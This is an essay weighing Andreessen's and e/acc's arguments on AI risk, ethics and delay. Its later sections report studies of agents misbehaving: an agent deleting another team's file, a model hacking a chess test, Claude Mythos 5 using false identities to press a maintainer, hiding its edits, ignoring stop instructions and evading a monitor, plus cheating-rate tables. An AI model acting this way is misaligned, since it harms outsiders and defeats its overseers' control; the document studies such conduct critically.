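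Andreessen also wants everyone to use as much energy as Americans do, and then a thousand times more. Americans use an average of about 9 kilowatts each, so at a thousand times that rate, 8.2 billion people would need about 74,000 terawatts, more than two-fifths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Nearly all of it would end up as heat, even if it came from clean nuclear power, and would warm the planet by tens of degrees. Andreessen does expect people to settle other planets, and most of this energy use would have to happen there.

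Beff Jezos and bayeslord respond to AI safety concerns by telling "AGI alarmists" (people who fear machines at least as capable as humans) that evolution will favour higher intelligence. They don't expect unconscious machines to take over, because they think conscious ones would outcompete them. They add that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" of life and compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. This might reassure somebody who only wants some kind of intelligence to survive, but it would alarm somebody who wants that to include people.

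Verdon doesn't seem to want or expect human extinction. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defended him, saying that he thinks a world with less consciousness would be worth less and that the real disagreement is over whether markets will keep AI aligned. But even if human extinction would make the world worse, that doesn't make it unlikely.

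The founders said almost nothing about AI ethics. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* does not mention bias, working conditions or accountability. It mentions surveillance once, as a "CCP-style panopticon" that would still fail to give planners enough control. In March 2023 the two founders debated safety on a podcast, Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate*, with one segment called "Why AI safety is the wrong frame" and another on the case for safety. The philosopher Émile Torres offers an explanation in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. Torres writes that e/acc and effective altruism imagine nearly the same future, so they would be about an inch apart on a map of ideologies five feet across, while AI ethics would be about three feet from both.

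If Torres is right, e/acc began as a dispute between closely related groups over how quickly to reach the same goal. Andreessen's rejection of both AI doom and AI ethics is therefore partly his own work. He extended the movement's case against slowing down to trust and safety and tech ethics, which he knew from the disputes over social media. He also disagrees with e/acc's founders, who are willing to see machines succeed humanity, whereas he insists that humans will always be the masters of technology.

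Supporters and critics have disagreed about the movement's politics from the start. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, called the movement nonpartisan and described himself as a moderate Democrat. A writer from the older accelerationist tradition quoted Tan in *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) and was amused to see the movement confirmed as "a centrist accelerationism". RealClearBooks' *Superhuman Fantasies* (May 2026) identified its followers as Silicon Valley technologists and the new right, and described Andreessen as effectively its self-appointed spokesman.

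### The argument that slowing AI is murder

Andreessen writes in the manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths which AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He doesn't set this out as an argument, but it needs four premises:

1. AI can prevent deaths that would otherwise happen.
2. Any slowing of AI delays or stops some of the AI that would prevent them, so more people die.
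3. Whoever slows AI is responsible for those deaths.
4. Being responsible for a preventable death in this way is a form of murder.

The first premise is very plausible. Andreessen mentions car crashes, pandemics and soldiers killed by their own side, and AI could reduce all three. The second premise is false as he states it, because of the word "any". If a hospital withdraws a faulty diagnostic system, it slows the use of AI and may save its patients. A more careful claim would be that slowing AI usually leads to more deaths, but whether that is true depends on what is slowed and what would have happened otherwise.

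Andreessen never describes that alternative. A six-month delay in training the largest models would have little effect on a hospital that is still learning to use last year's software. New medicines also have to pass trials in patients, which take years no matter how quickly a computer suggests the molecule. Andreessen's own caution about timing in April 2026 is consistent with this. The more everyday obstacles hold up the benefits of AI, the fewer deaths a short delay in building new models is likely to cause.

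He also leaves out the deaths that AI might cause. He lists pandemics among the things AI can fix but does not mention that someone might use AI to start one. He knew of this kind of danger, because he had accepted in the June essay that AI would help bad people do bad things. If both releasing and delaying AI can cause deaths, then by his reasoning a person who releases a dangerous system too early might be as guilty as one who releases a useful system too late.

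Philosophers have argued for decades about whether letting someone die is as bad as killing them. James Rachels imagined two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. One drowns the boy in the bath. The other comes in to do the same, but sees the boy slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels thought the second man was no better than the first. Many people agree about the case, but the second man wants the boy dead, whereas a legislator who votes for AI safety tests does not want anyone to die of cancer.

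Andreessen would do better to compare the regulator to someone who holds back a lifeguard. That is worse than failing to swim out, because the lifeguard was willing and able to help. The person's reason would still matter. If he thought the water was electrified, he might be mistaken or even negligent, but nobody would call him a murderer. Drug regulators are often in this position. In 1960 Frances Kelsey of the American Food and Drug Administration refused to approve thalidomide until its maker supplied better evidence of safety, which spared many American children the severe birth defects the drug caused elsewhere. Economists have since argued, with some justice, that the stricter rules Congress passed afterwards also kept useful medicines from patients. Judging drug regulation requires weighing these two effects against each other, and calling one of them murder doesn't help.

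The fourth premise would also make murderers of many other people. Well-run charities can save a life for a few thousand dollars, mostly by preventing malaria. If failing to prevent a preventable death is a form of murder, then anyone who invests that money in a crypto start-up instead is guilty of it. Peter Singer, the philosopher who did most to inspire effective altruism, has argued since 1972 that comfortable people do serious wrong when they fail to give. Andreessen can hardly agree, because elsewhere in the manifesto he quotes Adam Smith on the butcher, the brewer and the baker to argue that self-interest is good enough.

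Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, took Andreessen to mean that people who want guardrails on technology are no better than murderers. 404 Media put AI regulation in its headline, but Andreessen's word, "deceleration", covers more. It would also apply to a company that postpones a model because its own tests went badly, or a trust-and-safety team that asks for another week, so a claim that is mainly about medicine also counts against both safety and ethics.

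### How many lives a delay would have to save

The claim does have a serious question behind it, and a little arithmetic helps. Suppose that a delay of *d* years costs *L* lives a year that AI would have saved, and that it lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill *N* people. The delay costs *L* × *d* lives. It saves, on average, *N* multiplied by the reduction in the chance of disaster. The two are equal when the reduction is

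*L* × *d* / *N*.

About 60 million people die each year, and about 8.2 billion are alive. If AI could immediately prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.73 percentage points. If AI would save one million lives a year, slightly fewer than are lost on the world's roads, a cut of about 0.012 points would be enough.

| Length of delay | Reduction needed if AI saves 60 million lives a year | Reduction needed if AI saves 1 million lives a year |
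|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.18 points | 0.003 points |
| Six months | 0.37 points | 0.006 points |
| One year | 0.73 points | 0.012 points |
| Ten years | 7.3 points | 0.12 points |

The longest wait in Amodei's proposal is 90 days, and the pause letter proposed six months. There is a good case for delays of this length if the risk of extinction is a few per cent and waiting reduces it noticeably. If the risk is practically zero, as Andreessen thinks, even 90 days is too long. So the murder claim depends on first showing that AI will not kill everyone, and the manifesto contains no argument for that.

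The formula counts all deaths equally, although most of the 60 million are old and extinction would also kill children. If it counted years of life instead, and AI gave each person it saved ten more years while the average person alive has about forty left, the figure for a year's delay would drop from 0.73 to about 0.18 points. The formula also leaves out people not yet born and harms other than death, such as the poverty that faster growth might relieve or the discrimination that slower adoption might avoid.

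The case for delay also assumes that delay makes AI safer, which it may not. A pause in one country could let another take the lead, and researchers need to use the extra time well. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) adds that a superhuman AI might protect people from other disasters, such as engineered diseases, so waiting for it leaves them exposed for longer. Delay therefore tends to help if AI is a large part of the total risk and to hurt if it is a small part. McAleese also considers a hardware overhang, in which computer chips accumulate during a pause and AI capabilities jump when it ends. He recommends developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, later called a similar idea defensive acceleration.

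The economist Charles Jones weighed growth from AI against the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes people's consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year, and society can stop using it at any time and keep what it has gained. Society should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the ratio of growth to risk. Jones starts with a year of life worth about six times a year's consumption. If every doubling of income is equally welcome, society should use AI for 40 years, becoming about 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling matters somewhat less than the last, it should stop after four or five years, having accepted a risk of about 4 per cent.

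Both assumptions are reasonable, so the model can't determine what a government should do, but it does show how much the acceptable risk depends on what the growth provides. Jones found that people should accept much larger risks if AI also makes them live longer. He may have become more cautious since. In early 2026, Shapira interviewed the economist Noah Smith in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, and Smith said Jones had told him that he now expects the dangers to arrive before the greatest benefits. If they do, an early delay would lose few lives and could avoid a good deal of risk.

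Nick Bostrom has reached very different answers by counting different people. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he included everyone who might ever live and concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considered only people alive now. They have about 40 years left on average, and might have about 1,400 if a superintelligence stopped ageing. On those numbers, they should prefer building it to never building it even if the chance of it killing them were as high as 97 per cent. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

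The later paper comes closest to a rigorous version of Andreessen's claim, and it supports haste far more than many people in AI safety would like. But Bostrom still accounts for the risk. When he assumes that safety research can progress during a delay, he often finds it best to move quickly until the system is nearly ready and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, a pause that would count as murder under Andreessen's claim.

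### The Precautionary Principle

Andreessen blames much of the world's caution on the Precautionary Principle. He writes that it would have prevented almost all progress since the discovery of fire, and that its inventors meant it to stop civilian nuclear power. That origin is doubtful, since scholars usually trace the principle to West German policy on air pollution in the early 1970s. The best-known version, from the Rio Declaration of 1992, is fairly mild. Under it, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage.

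His argument about nuclear power itself is stronger. Coal smoke kills many more people than reactors do, and the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution. People who opposed reactors on safety grounds probably made the world more dangerous, although high costs and weak demand for electricity also stopped many plants.

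The strict form of the precautionary principle, which demands proof of safety first, deserves most of Andreessen's criticism. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pointed out that it forbids everything, including regulation, because regulation can also do harm. But Andreessen makes the reverse mistake when he claims that slowing AI is murder. He treats the unproven harm of slowing down as decisive and gives no weight to the unproven harm of going ahead. Estimating the two harms and comparing them would correct both errors.

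Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, makes a more sympathetic case for impatience. The American government once treated cryptographic code as a munition and tightly controlled its export, and technologists campaigned for the right to share it. With AI, she writes, some technologists are dwelling on harms "before the impact is clear". The campaigners were right about cryptography, and banks and shops now depend on it. Waiting to see is reasonable when people can survive a mistake and correct it, as they did with fire, but some of the warnings about AI concern mistakes that nobody could correct.

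These arguments don't apply to most of AI ethics. Buolamwini and Gebru measured errors in products that companies were already selling, so they weren't asking anyone to guard against an uncertain future harm. Someone who completely rejects the Precautionary Principle can still want a company to fix such errors.

### Optimists who disagree

Several people who share Andreessen's view of growth have rejected his conclusions. Nate Silver, a former professional poker player, objected to the manifesto's haste because of existential risk. His book *On the Edge* (2024) describes a group he calls "the River", which ranges from professional gamblers to Silicon Valley founders. A LessWrong *Book review* describes its members as analytical, competitive and tolerant of risk. Good gamblers also avoid going broke. A bet with a 51 per cent chance of doubling your money and a 49 per cent chance of losing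 it all is favourable on average, but someone who stakes everything on it ten times in a row has about a 1 in 840 chance of having anything left.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has founded two AI companies, replied to the manifesto, "I am a techno-optimist, too." He added that optimism about the long run meant working to recognise and address risks, rather than treating the people who point them out as the enemy. Marcus signed the pause letter in March 2023 and has long complained about chatbots that spread falsehoods, so his concerns cover both AI safety and AI ethics. Rachyl Jones (2023), in *Silicon Valley rushes to save the case for techno-optimism*, quoted his reply and noted that Sam Altman had said much the same as Andreessen that week without causing nearly as much outcry. Altman didn't accuse anyone of murder, though he agreed with Andreessen that safety shouldn't hold up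 the release of new technology.

In *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, Noah Smith endorsed the manifesto but distinguished several beliefs that it treats as one, including that there is plenty of technology left to discover and that new technology will make the world better. Either belief can be passive, meaning that things will go well whatever people do, or active, meaning that they will go well only with the right policies. Smith is mostly an active optimist. He thinks factory work became tolerable, and meat, cars and air travel became safe, only after years of regulation.

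Smith also draws the opposite lesson from Andreessen about innovators keeping so little of the value they create. He argues that if most of the benefit goes to other people, companies will spend too little on research, and governments should make up the difference. He therefore removes statism, bureaucracy and monopoly from Andreessen's list of enemies. The American government helped create the internet and the Covid vaccines, a telephone monopoly's laboratories produced the transistor, and a competent bureaucracy could approve building projects faster than the courts do. He defends sustainability with a story about a small band of people who live on fruit and learn to cook the seeds, which lets them eat better until the trees die out. Smith would prefer that they learn to plant some of the seeds rather than give up cooking them.

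In 2023 Smith did not think language models could threaten humanity, but by February 2026 he had changed his mind. Smith (2026), in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, compared living with AI to sleeping next to a tiger. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* he explained that he had thought of language models as things that talk, and had not foreseen that they would write and run software by themselves. He most fears that a person who wants to kill everyone will have AI agents design and order a set of deadly viruses. He still thinks a superintelligence would be unlikely to choose to exterminate people.

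Smith told Shapira that he now puts the chance of extinction or the collapse of civilisation at about 10 per cent, where he might earlier have given 1 per cent for collapse. This is a rough estimate, which he reached partly by arguing with AI models until they raised their own from 1.5 per cent, and he expects that there would be survivors. But the higher figure makes delay much more valuable. Suppose that the disaster would kill nine people in ten, and that AI could otherwise prevent all 60 million deaths a year, the assumption most favourable to Andreessen. To save as many lives as it lost, a year's delay would have to remove about four-fifths of the danger if the risk were 1 per cent, but only about a twelfth if it were 10 per cent.

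## The claim that AI extinction risk is a category error

The case for developing AI quickly depends on AI being very unlikely to kill everyone, and Andreessen argues for that only in the June essay. He calls the fear of extinction "a profound category error", because a machine is the wrong kind of thing to want anybody dead, and "non-scientific", because nobody can test it.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the idea of a category mistake famous in 1949 with the story of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is. The visitor has misunderstood what sort of thing a university is, and showing him more buildings wouldn't help. If Andreessen is right, people who ask how likely AI is to kill us are making the same kind of mistake, and no probability, however low, would be a correct answer.

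### The argument and its premises

In the a16z version of the essay, Andreessen begins with Prometheus, Frankenstein and the Terminator films, which he reads as signs of an old fear that our inventions will rise up against us. He argues that AI is "math – code – computers" that people build, own, use and control, and that it won't come alive "any more than your toaster will". Because AI isn't alive and didn't evolve to fight for survival as animals did, he concludes that it has no goals and so can't decide to kill anyone.

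AI is code, but so are computer viruses, and the people who write them can lose control of them. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, wrote and released a small program that he meant to spread quietly. It copied itself so often that it disabled thousands of machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time, and Morris couldn't stop it. Engineers understand a modern AI model less well than Morris understood his program, because they don't write its behaviour line by line. They write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model does well on chosen examples, and they have to find out afterwards what it does in other situations.

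Andreessen can't assume that people will stay in control of AI, because that is the point in dispute. He lists control alongside building and owning as if the three came together, but people own plenty of things they can't control, such as dogs and oil wells.

His argument from evolution is stronger. Evolution explains why animals fear death and fight over territory, and a program that has never had to survive has no obvious reason to do either. But training can also produce goal-directed behaviour, because it too keeps what scores well and discards the rest. It can produce a program that plays chess to win, although none of the program's predecessors had to find food.

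A thing can be dangerous without being alive. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, but the smallpox virus killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century.

### Life, desire and goals

Andreessen writes that AI has no goals "because it's not alive", which assumes that life, desire and goals always occur together. They don't have to. A tree is alive, but few people think it wants anything. Desire in the ordinary sense requires some sort of mind, and philosophers disagree about whether a machine could have one. Behaving as if pursuing a goal requires much less. A system does this if it chooses actions based on their expected results and tries something else when the first attempt fails.

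The philosopher Daniel Dennett used chess computers to make this point. A chess computer isn't alive and presumably isn't eager to win, but the best way to predict its next move is to assume that it is trying to. Unlike a toaster, it works around obstacles. If you block its attack on one side of the board, it will search for one on the other.

The usual case for existential risk requires only this goal-seeking behaviour, great ability and a badly chosen goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, as Bostrom did later, that very different goals call for many of the same intermediate steps. A system with almost any long task will do better if it stays switched on, has more money and computing power, and nobody changes its instructions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. The robot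 might therefore resist being switched off without any fear of death.

In most versions of this argument, people die because they are in the way, or because the system uses up something they need. Andreessen describes an AI that will "decide to literally kill humanity", which is closer to the films than to the papers. The argument may still be wrong. Perhaps nobody will build a system that capable, or perhaps engineers will learn to specify goals well enough. But those are factual questions that don't depend on whether AI is alive.

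### A program that frees up space

A small case from a safety test shows how a harmless goal can go wrong. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an AI agent (a program that carries out a task step by step on its own) that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

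Suppose the storage also held 5,000 megabytes of old files nobody needed, and losing the big file did the other team harm equal to the value of 20,000 megabytes of space. Suppose too that the agent maximises only the space it frees, while the people who set the task care about that space minus the harm to others.

| Action | Space freed (the agent's target) | Harm to the other team | Value to the people |
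|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the old files | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Delete the old files and the big file | 14,100 | 20,000 | −5,900 |

The agent deletes everything, because 14,100 is more than 5,000. It needs no ill will, and it needn't even represent the other team's existence.

Suppose the agent can ask the owner of the big file for permission, and the owner would refuse nine times out of ten. Asking yields an average of 0.9 × 5,000 + 0.1 × 14,100 = 5,910 megabytes, well below the 14,100 it gets by not asking. An agent that can predict the refusal does better by its own target if it doesn't ask. By the same arithmetic, it would also do better if it prevented someone from switching it off halfway through.

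Counting the harm in the target would fix this case, but people have to anticipate each harm, and a more capable system can find routes they haven't thought of. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Palisade Research told AI models to beat a chess engine far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 won no games normally, but in 88 per cent of its runs it hacked the test environment, for example by editing the file that stored the board. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36 per cent of 123 runs.

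### Patel's reply and the more careful sceptics

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had interviewed Andreessen a few months before, answered the June essay point by point in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI* (2023). He agreed that people overstated the risks from misinformation and inequality, that regulation was often counterproductive, and that it would be bad for China to take the lead. But he complained that Andreessen hadn't engaged with the worry that people might fail to control AI as it reached and then surpassed human ability. Describing AI as code doesn't answer that worry. Microsoft's Bing chatbot was also code, and in February 2023 it threatened users in ways that Microsoft hadn't planned.

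Patel is an awkward opponent for Andreessen because he shares much of Andreessen's impatience with regulation and talk of social harm. Andreessen reportedly blocked him on Twitter in response, and doesn't seem to have published an answer to his arguments.

In a 2019 Scientific American article, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate. They said people have that drive because they descend from social primates who competed for rank, and engineers have no need to build it into a machine. Their argument is similar to Andreessen's point about evolution but more defensible, because they accept that machines can have goals. It is a good reply to anyone who expects AI to be ambitious by nature, but it doesn't really answer Omohundro, because a system might acquire power just to finish its task.

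Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, suggested in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very capable AI could consist of many separate services, each with a limited job and no lasting aims. A year earlier, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had pointed out that the mathematics of rational choice doesn't show that an intelligent system must pursue some far-reaching goal, because any behaviour can be described as maximising something, even a rock's lying still.

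Together, these arguments suggest that an AI system will have only the goals people give it, will pursue them only while the task lasts, and will have no general tendency to survive or expand. This reasonably described the products people used in June 2023, when ChatGPT answered a question and then stopped. Since then, companies have built agents that work for hours or days, because customers will pay for a system that keeps working until the job is done. Sceptics can still argue that the goals of these agents come from the customer, but they can no longer argue that AI has no use for goals.

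### The charge that nobody can test the fear

Andreessen asks the people who fear extinction, "What is the testable hypothesis?" He also asks what would falsify it and how anyone would recognise "a danger zone". He says they mostly answer that he can't prove extinction won't happen, and he soon compares them to a cult.

This charge is hard to reconcile with the first one. If the claim that AI could kill people is a category error, there is nothing to test, just as no search of Oxford would settle the visitor's question. If the claim does need testing, it is an ordinary claim about the world and might be true.

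Andreessen has a point about some of his opponents. If they treat a badly behaved AI as evidence of danger and assume a well-behaved one is waiting for its chance, then no behaviour could count against their theory. Nobody can run an experiment on human extinction either. But anyone who is sure that AI won't kill us has the same problem, since every year without a catastrophe fits both views.

People assess the risk of other rare disasters by testing the steps that would lead to them. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown without causing one, by testing pumps and valves and working out what would happen if several failed together. Similarly, AI researchers can test whether models use forbidden means to finish a task or continue when told to stop, and whether they are able to hide from monitoring or copy themselves to other computers. They can also test whether better training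 removes the problem.

Some of this work was under way before Andreessen wrote. Before GPT-4's release in March 2023, a team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested the hypothesis that early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources without help, and found, reassuringly, that they couldn't. The question about the danger zone was useful but harder to answer, because there was no agreed threshold in 2023. Later, a16z came to support testing models for dangerous capabilities, which would be pointless if the danger were a confusion about words.

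### Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026

In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found some evidence by accident. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff were comparing two simulated computer networks used to measure hacking ability. They ran seven models a total of 122 times on a security challenge. To see the most the models could do, they allowed access to the open internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

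In ten of the runs, a model acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created false identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, and when someone questioned the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, or told it not to. In some runs, a set-up mistake also made the task look impossible by permitted means, but this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because the model sometimes acted the same way when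 it had the instructions it needed.

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as simulated, so it may have made an honest mistake. AISI (2026) returned to the incident in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, partly to find out whether it had. In the technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident from just before the model submitted the code. They added up to 16 clarifications to its notes, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let it continue with simulated tools that had no internet connection, and separately asked it about the situation.

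With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often argued that a project with instructions for an AI coding assistant must have an AI maintainer, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the model's "motivations" (their quotation marks in both cases) were probably directed at completing the task.

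They tested whether other models did the same by writing 100 simulated hacking exercises in which a model might attack an outsider, and running eight models through them between two and five times. The table shows the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and the main reason the model gave in its written reasoning for holding back in the other runs.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
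|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

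GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same rate, but GPT-5.5 might well do worse where an attack is easier. The drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 is encouraging, and may mean that Anthropic found a way to train most of this behaviour out. But Anthropic's newer models also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. GPT-6 Astra's figure is doubtful for another reason, since it stated in 89 per cent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

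### Cheating on ordinary tasks

All of this concerns hacking exercises, where a model can be excused for behaving like a hacker. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The deleted file was one example. Faisal reports that each model went through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with every variant repeated five times.

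Of the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8 per cent of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0 and 18.6 per cent. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Such large differences suggest that cheating depends heavily on how a company trains its models, and that a company can reduce it.

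An earlier study suggests the same. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. CyberScoop noted that more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and that the researchers attributed the behaviour to training methods. The researchers also cautioned that cheating doesn't imply a human-like intention to deceive.

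Gray Swan's tracker lists cheating under loss of control, which it classes as a catastrophic risk, and bias under general risks. A laboratory can measure cheating and bias whether or not the model is alive.

### What the tests leave open

"AI doesn't want" may still be true if wanting means feeling something. None of these tests measured feelings, and Mythos 5 could have behaved as it did without any. But the tests did find the goal-seeking behaviour that the case for existential risk requires. Unlike a toaster, Mythos 5 looked for another way to finish its task when the intended way failed, and some of the ways it found involved deceiving real people. The results also count against the premise that people control AI, since the model sometimes continued despite an instruction in its notes not to attack.

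Andreessen asked for a testable hypothesis, and at least one step of the argument for extinction risk can be stated as one: advanced models will attack outsiders when a task is hard. Mythos 5's behavior supports this prediction, but Opus 5.5's so far does not.

A rejected piece of code is a long way from extinction. Mythos 5 was pursuing a task AISI had set, as the sceptics would expect, and there is no sign that it had any other aim. AISI ended the runs within an hour of the first alert. METR, a non-profit that grew out of the team that tested GPT-4, keeps a list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its instructions and deceived someone, but none in which an agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence. METR judges that the agents' observed abilities fell well short of what they would need to hold out against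 a determined effort to shut them down.

That is the best current evidence against an imminent catastrophe, but it concerns AI's ability, which has been rising quickly. Monitoring may also become less reliable. Järviniemi and colleagues mention another incident, in which Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 was doing because the model's written reasoning made its actions sound legitimate. These findings make the early steps of the argument more credible, but they don't provide a probability of extinction or establish whether a future system could defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

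### Andreessen since 2023

Andreessen doesn't seem to have withdrawn the category-error argument, but he hasn't always described AI as a mere appliance. In the October manifesto he wrote that "we are literally making sand think", and in the June essay itself he expected AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world". If he is right about that, a system with a badly specified goal could do enormous damage whether or not it wants anything.

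Andreessen has also used practical arguments. In a June 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that a hostile AI would struggle to get the chips it needed. By April 2026 he was complaining that doomers expected change too quickly. These objections are better because they accept that the danger is conceivable and give reasons to think it small or distant. They also depend on the supply of chips and the capability of models, so he would have to keep checking whether they still hold.

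## The claim that "harmful" AI output is a pretext for censorship

Andreessen dismisses the fear of extinction by describing what machines are, but on AI ethics he mostly describes the people who complain of harm and what he thinks they would do with the power to prevent it.

The second of the five risks in the June essay is that AI will ruin society by producing "harmful" output. In the text on a16z's website, he puts "harmful" in quotation marks and attributes the word to "this kind of doomer". He summarizes the worry as "If the murder robots don't get us, the hate speech and misinformation will."

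His evidence comes from social media, where he says governments and activists spent years pressing platforms to suppress posts. He concedes that every country bans some content and that nearly every society rejects child pornography and incitement to violence, so any service that produces speech will have some restrictions. But he argues that once a company has a system for removing a slur, or a false report that the Pope is dead, officials and pressure groups will demand that it remove more and more. He writes that the slippery slope "is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability". He believes the same people have now moved on to AI, and he ends by urging readers not to let "the thought police" suppress it.

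By pairing algorithmic bias with hate speech in a parenthesis, he turns a claim about how software treats people into one about what it may output. In the October manifesto, he keeps the labels "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" but drops the argument.

### What "alignment" meant

Andreessen calls the word "alignment" a "tipoff" to what these people want, because he thinks they introduced it when they took over the AI safety movement. He says the movement's original members now want to call their topic "AI notkilleveryoneism".

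The word began with the people he thinks lost control of it. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda for Yudkowsky's institute MIRI, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) used "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalled in the forum discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined* that the institute's drafts still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. He thought Stuart Russell had suggested the term, but Russell told another commenter that he hadn't coined it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the underlying concern back to at least 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that we should be sure a machine's purpose is the one we really want.

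The newest term in Andreessen's history, "AI notkilleveryoneism", doesn't fit that history either. In March 2023, MIRI (2023) used it as a synonym for alignment, writing of an "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem".

He may also have the direction of the change backwards. A commenter in *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* thought that people concerned with existential risk preferred "alignment" because "AI safety" had come to cover other ethical and security problems. Similarly, David Krueger, a founding research director at AISI, writes in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that researchers adopted "AI safety" around 2015 partly to make their field respectable, by including problems like stopping self-driving cars from crashing.

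Andreessen was right that the meaning of "alignment" was changing. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger dates the change to GPT-3, a 2020 language model that could only continue text. If a user typed a list of fruits with their French names and ended it with "Apple", the model would probably supply "Pomme", but it didn't reliably follow a plain request to translate. Companies used alignment techniques to make such models follow instructions, and people began to use "alignment" to mean getting a chatbot to behave as its maker wanted. Krueger adds that racial and gender bias were major early targets of this work. Someone who first heard the word through ChatGPT could easily think it had always been about offensive output.

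So the word's meaning widened for practical reasons, which didn't require anyone to capture a movement. Because the word was invented for the problem of getting a machine to do what people want, it is poor evidence of a plan to police speech.

### Whose values?

His next question, "Whose human values?", is a good one regardless of how the word arose, and researchers were asking it years earlier. One of the essay's links appears to lead to *How Do We Align Artificial Intelligence with Human Values?* (Conn, 2017), a Future of Life Institute article. In it, the computer scientist Stefano Ermon says that people from different cultures and backgrounds would have very different opinions about what those values are, and that this is the real challenge. The field has made little progress on the question. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of 94 alignment papers, concludes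 that researchers still pay too little attention to whose values a system should follow.

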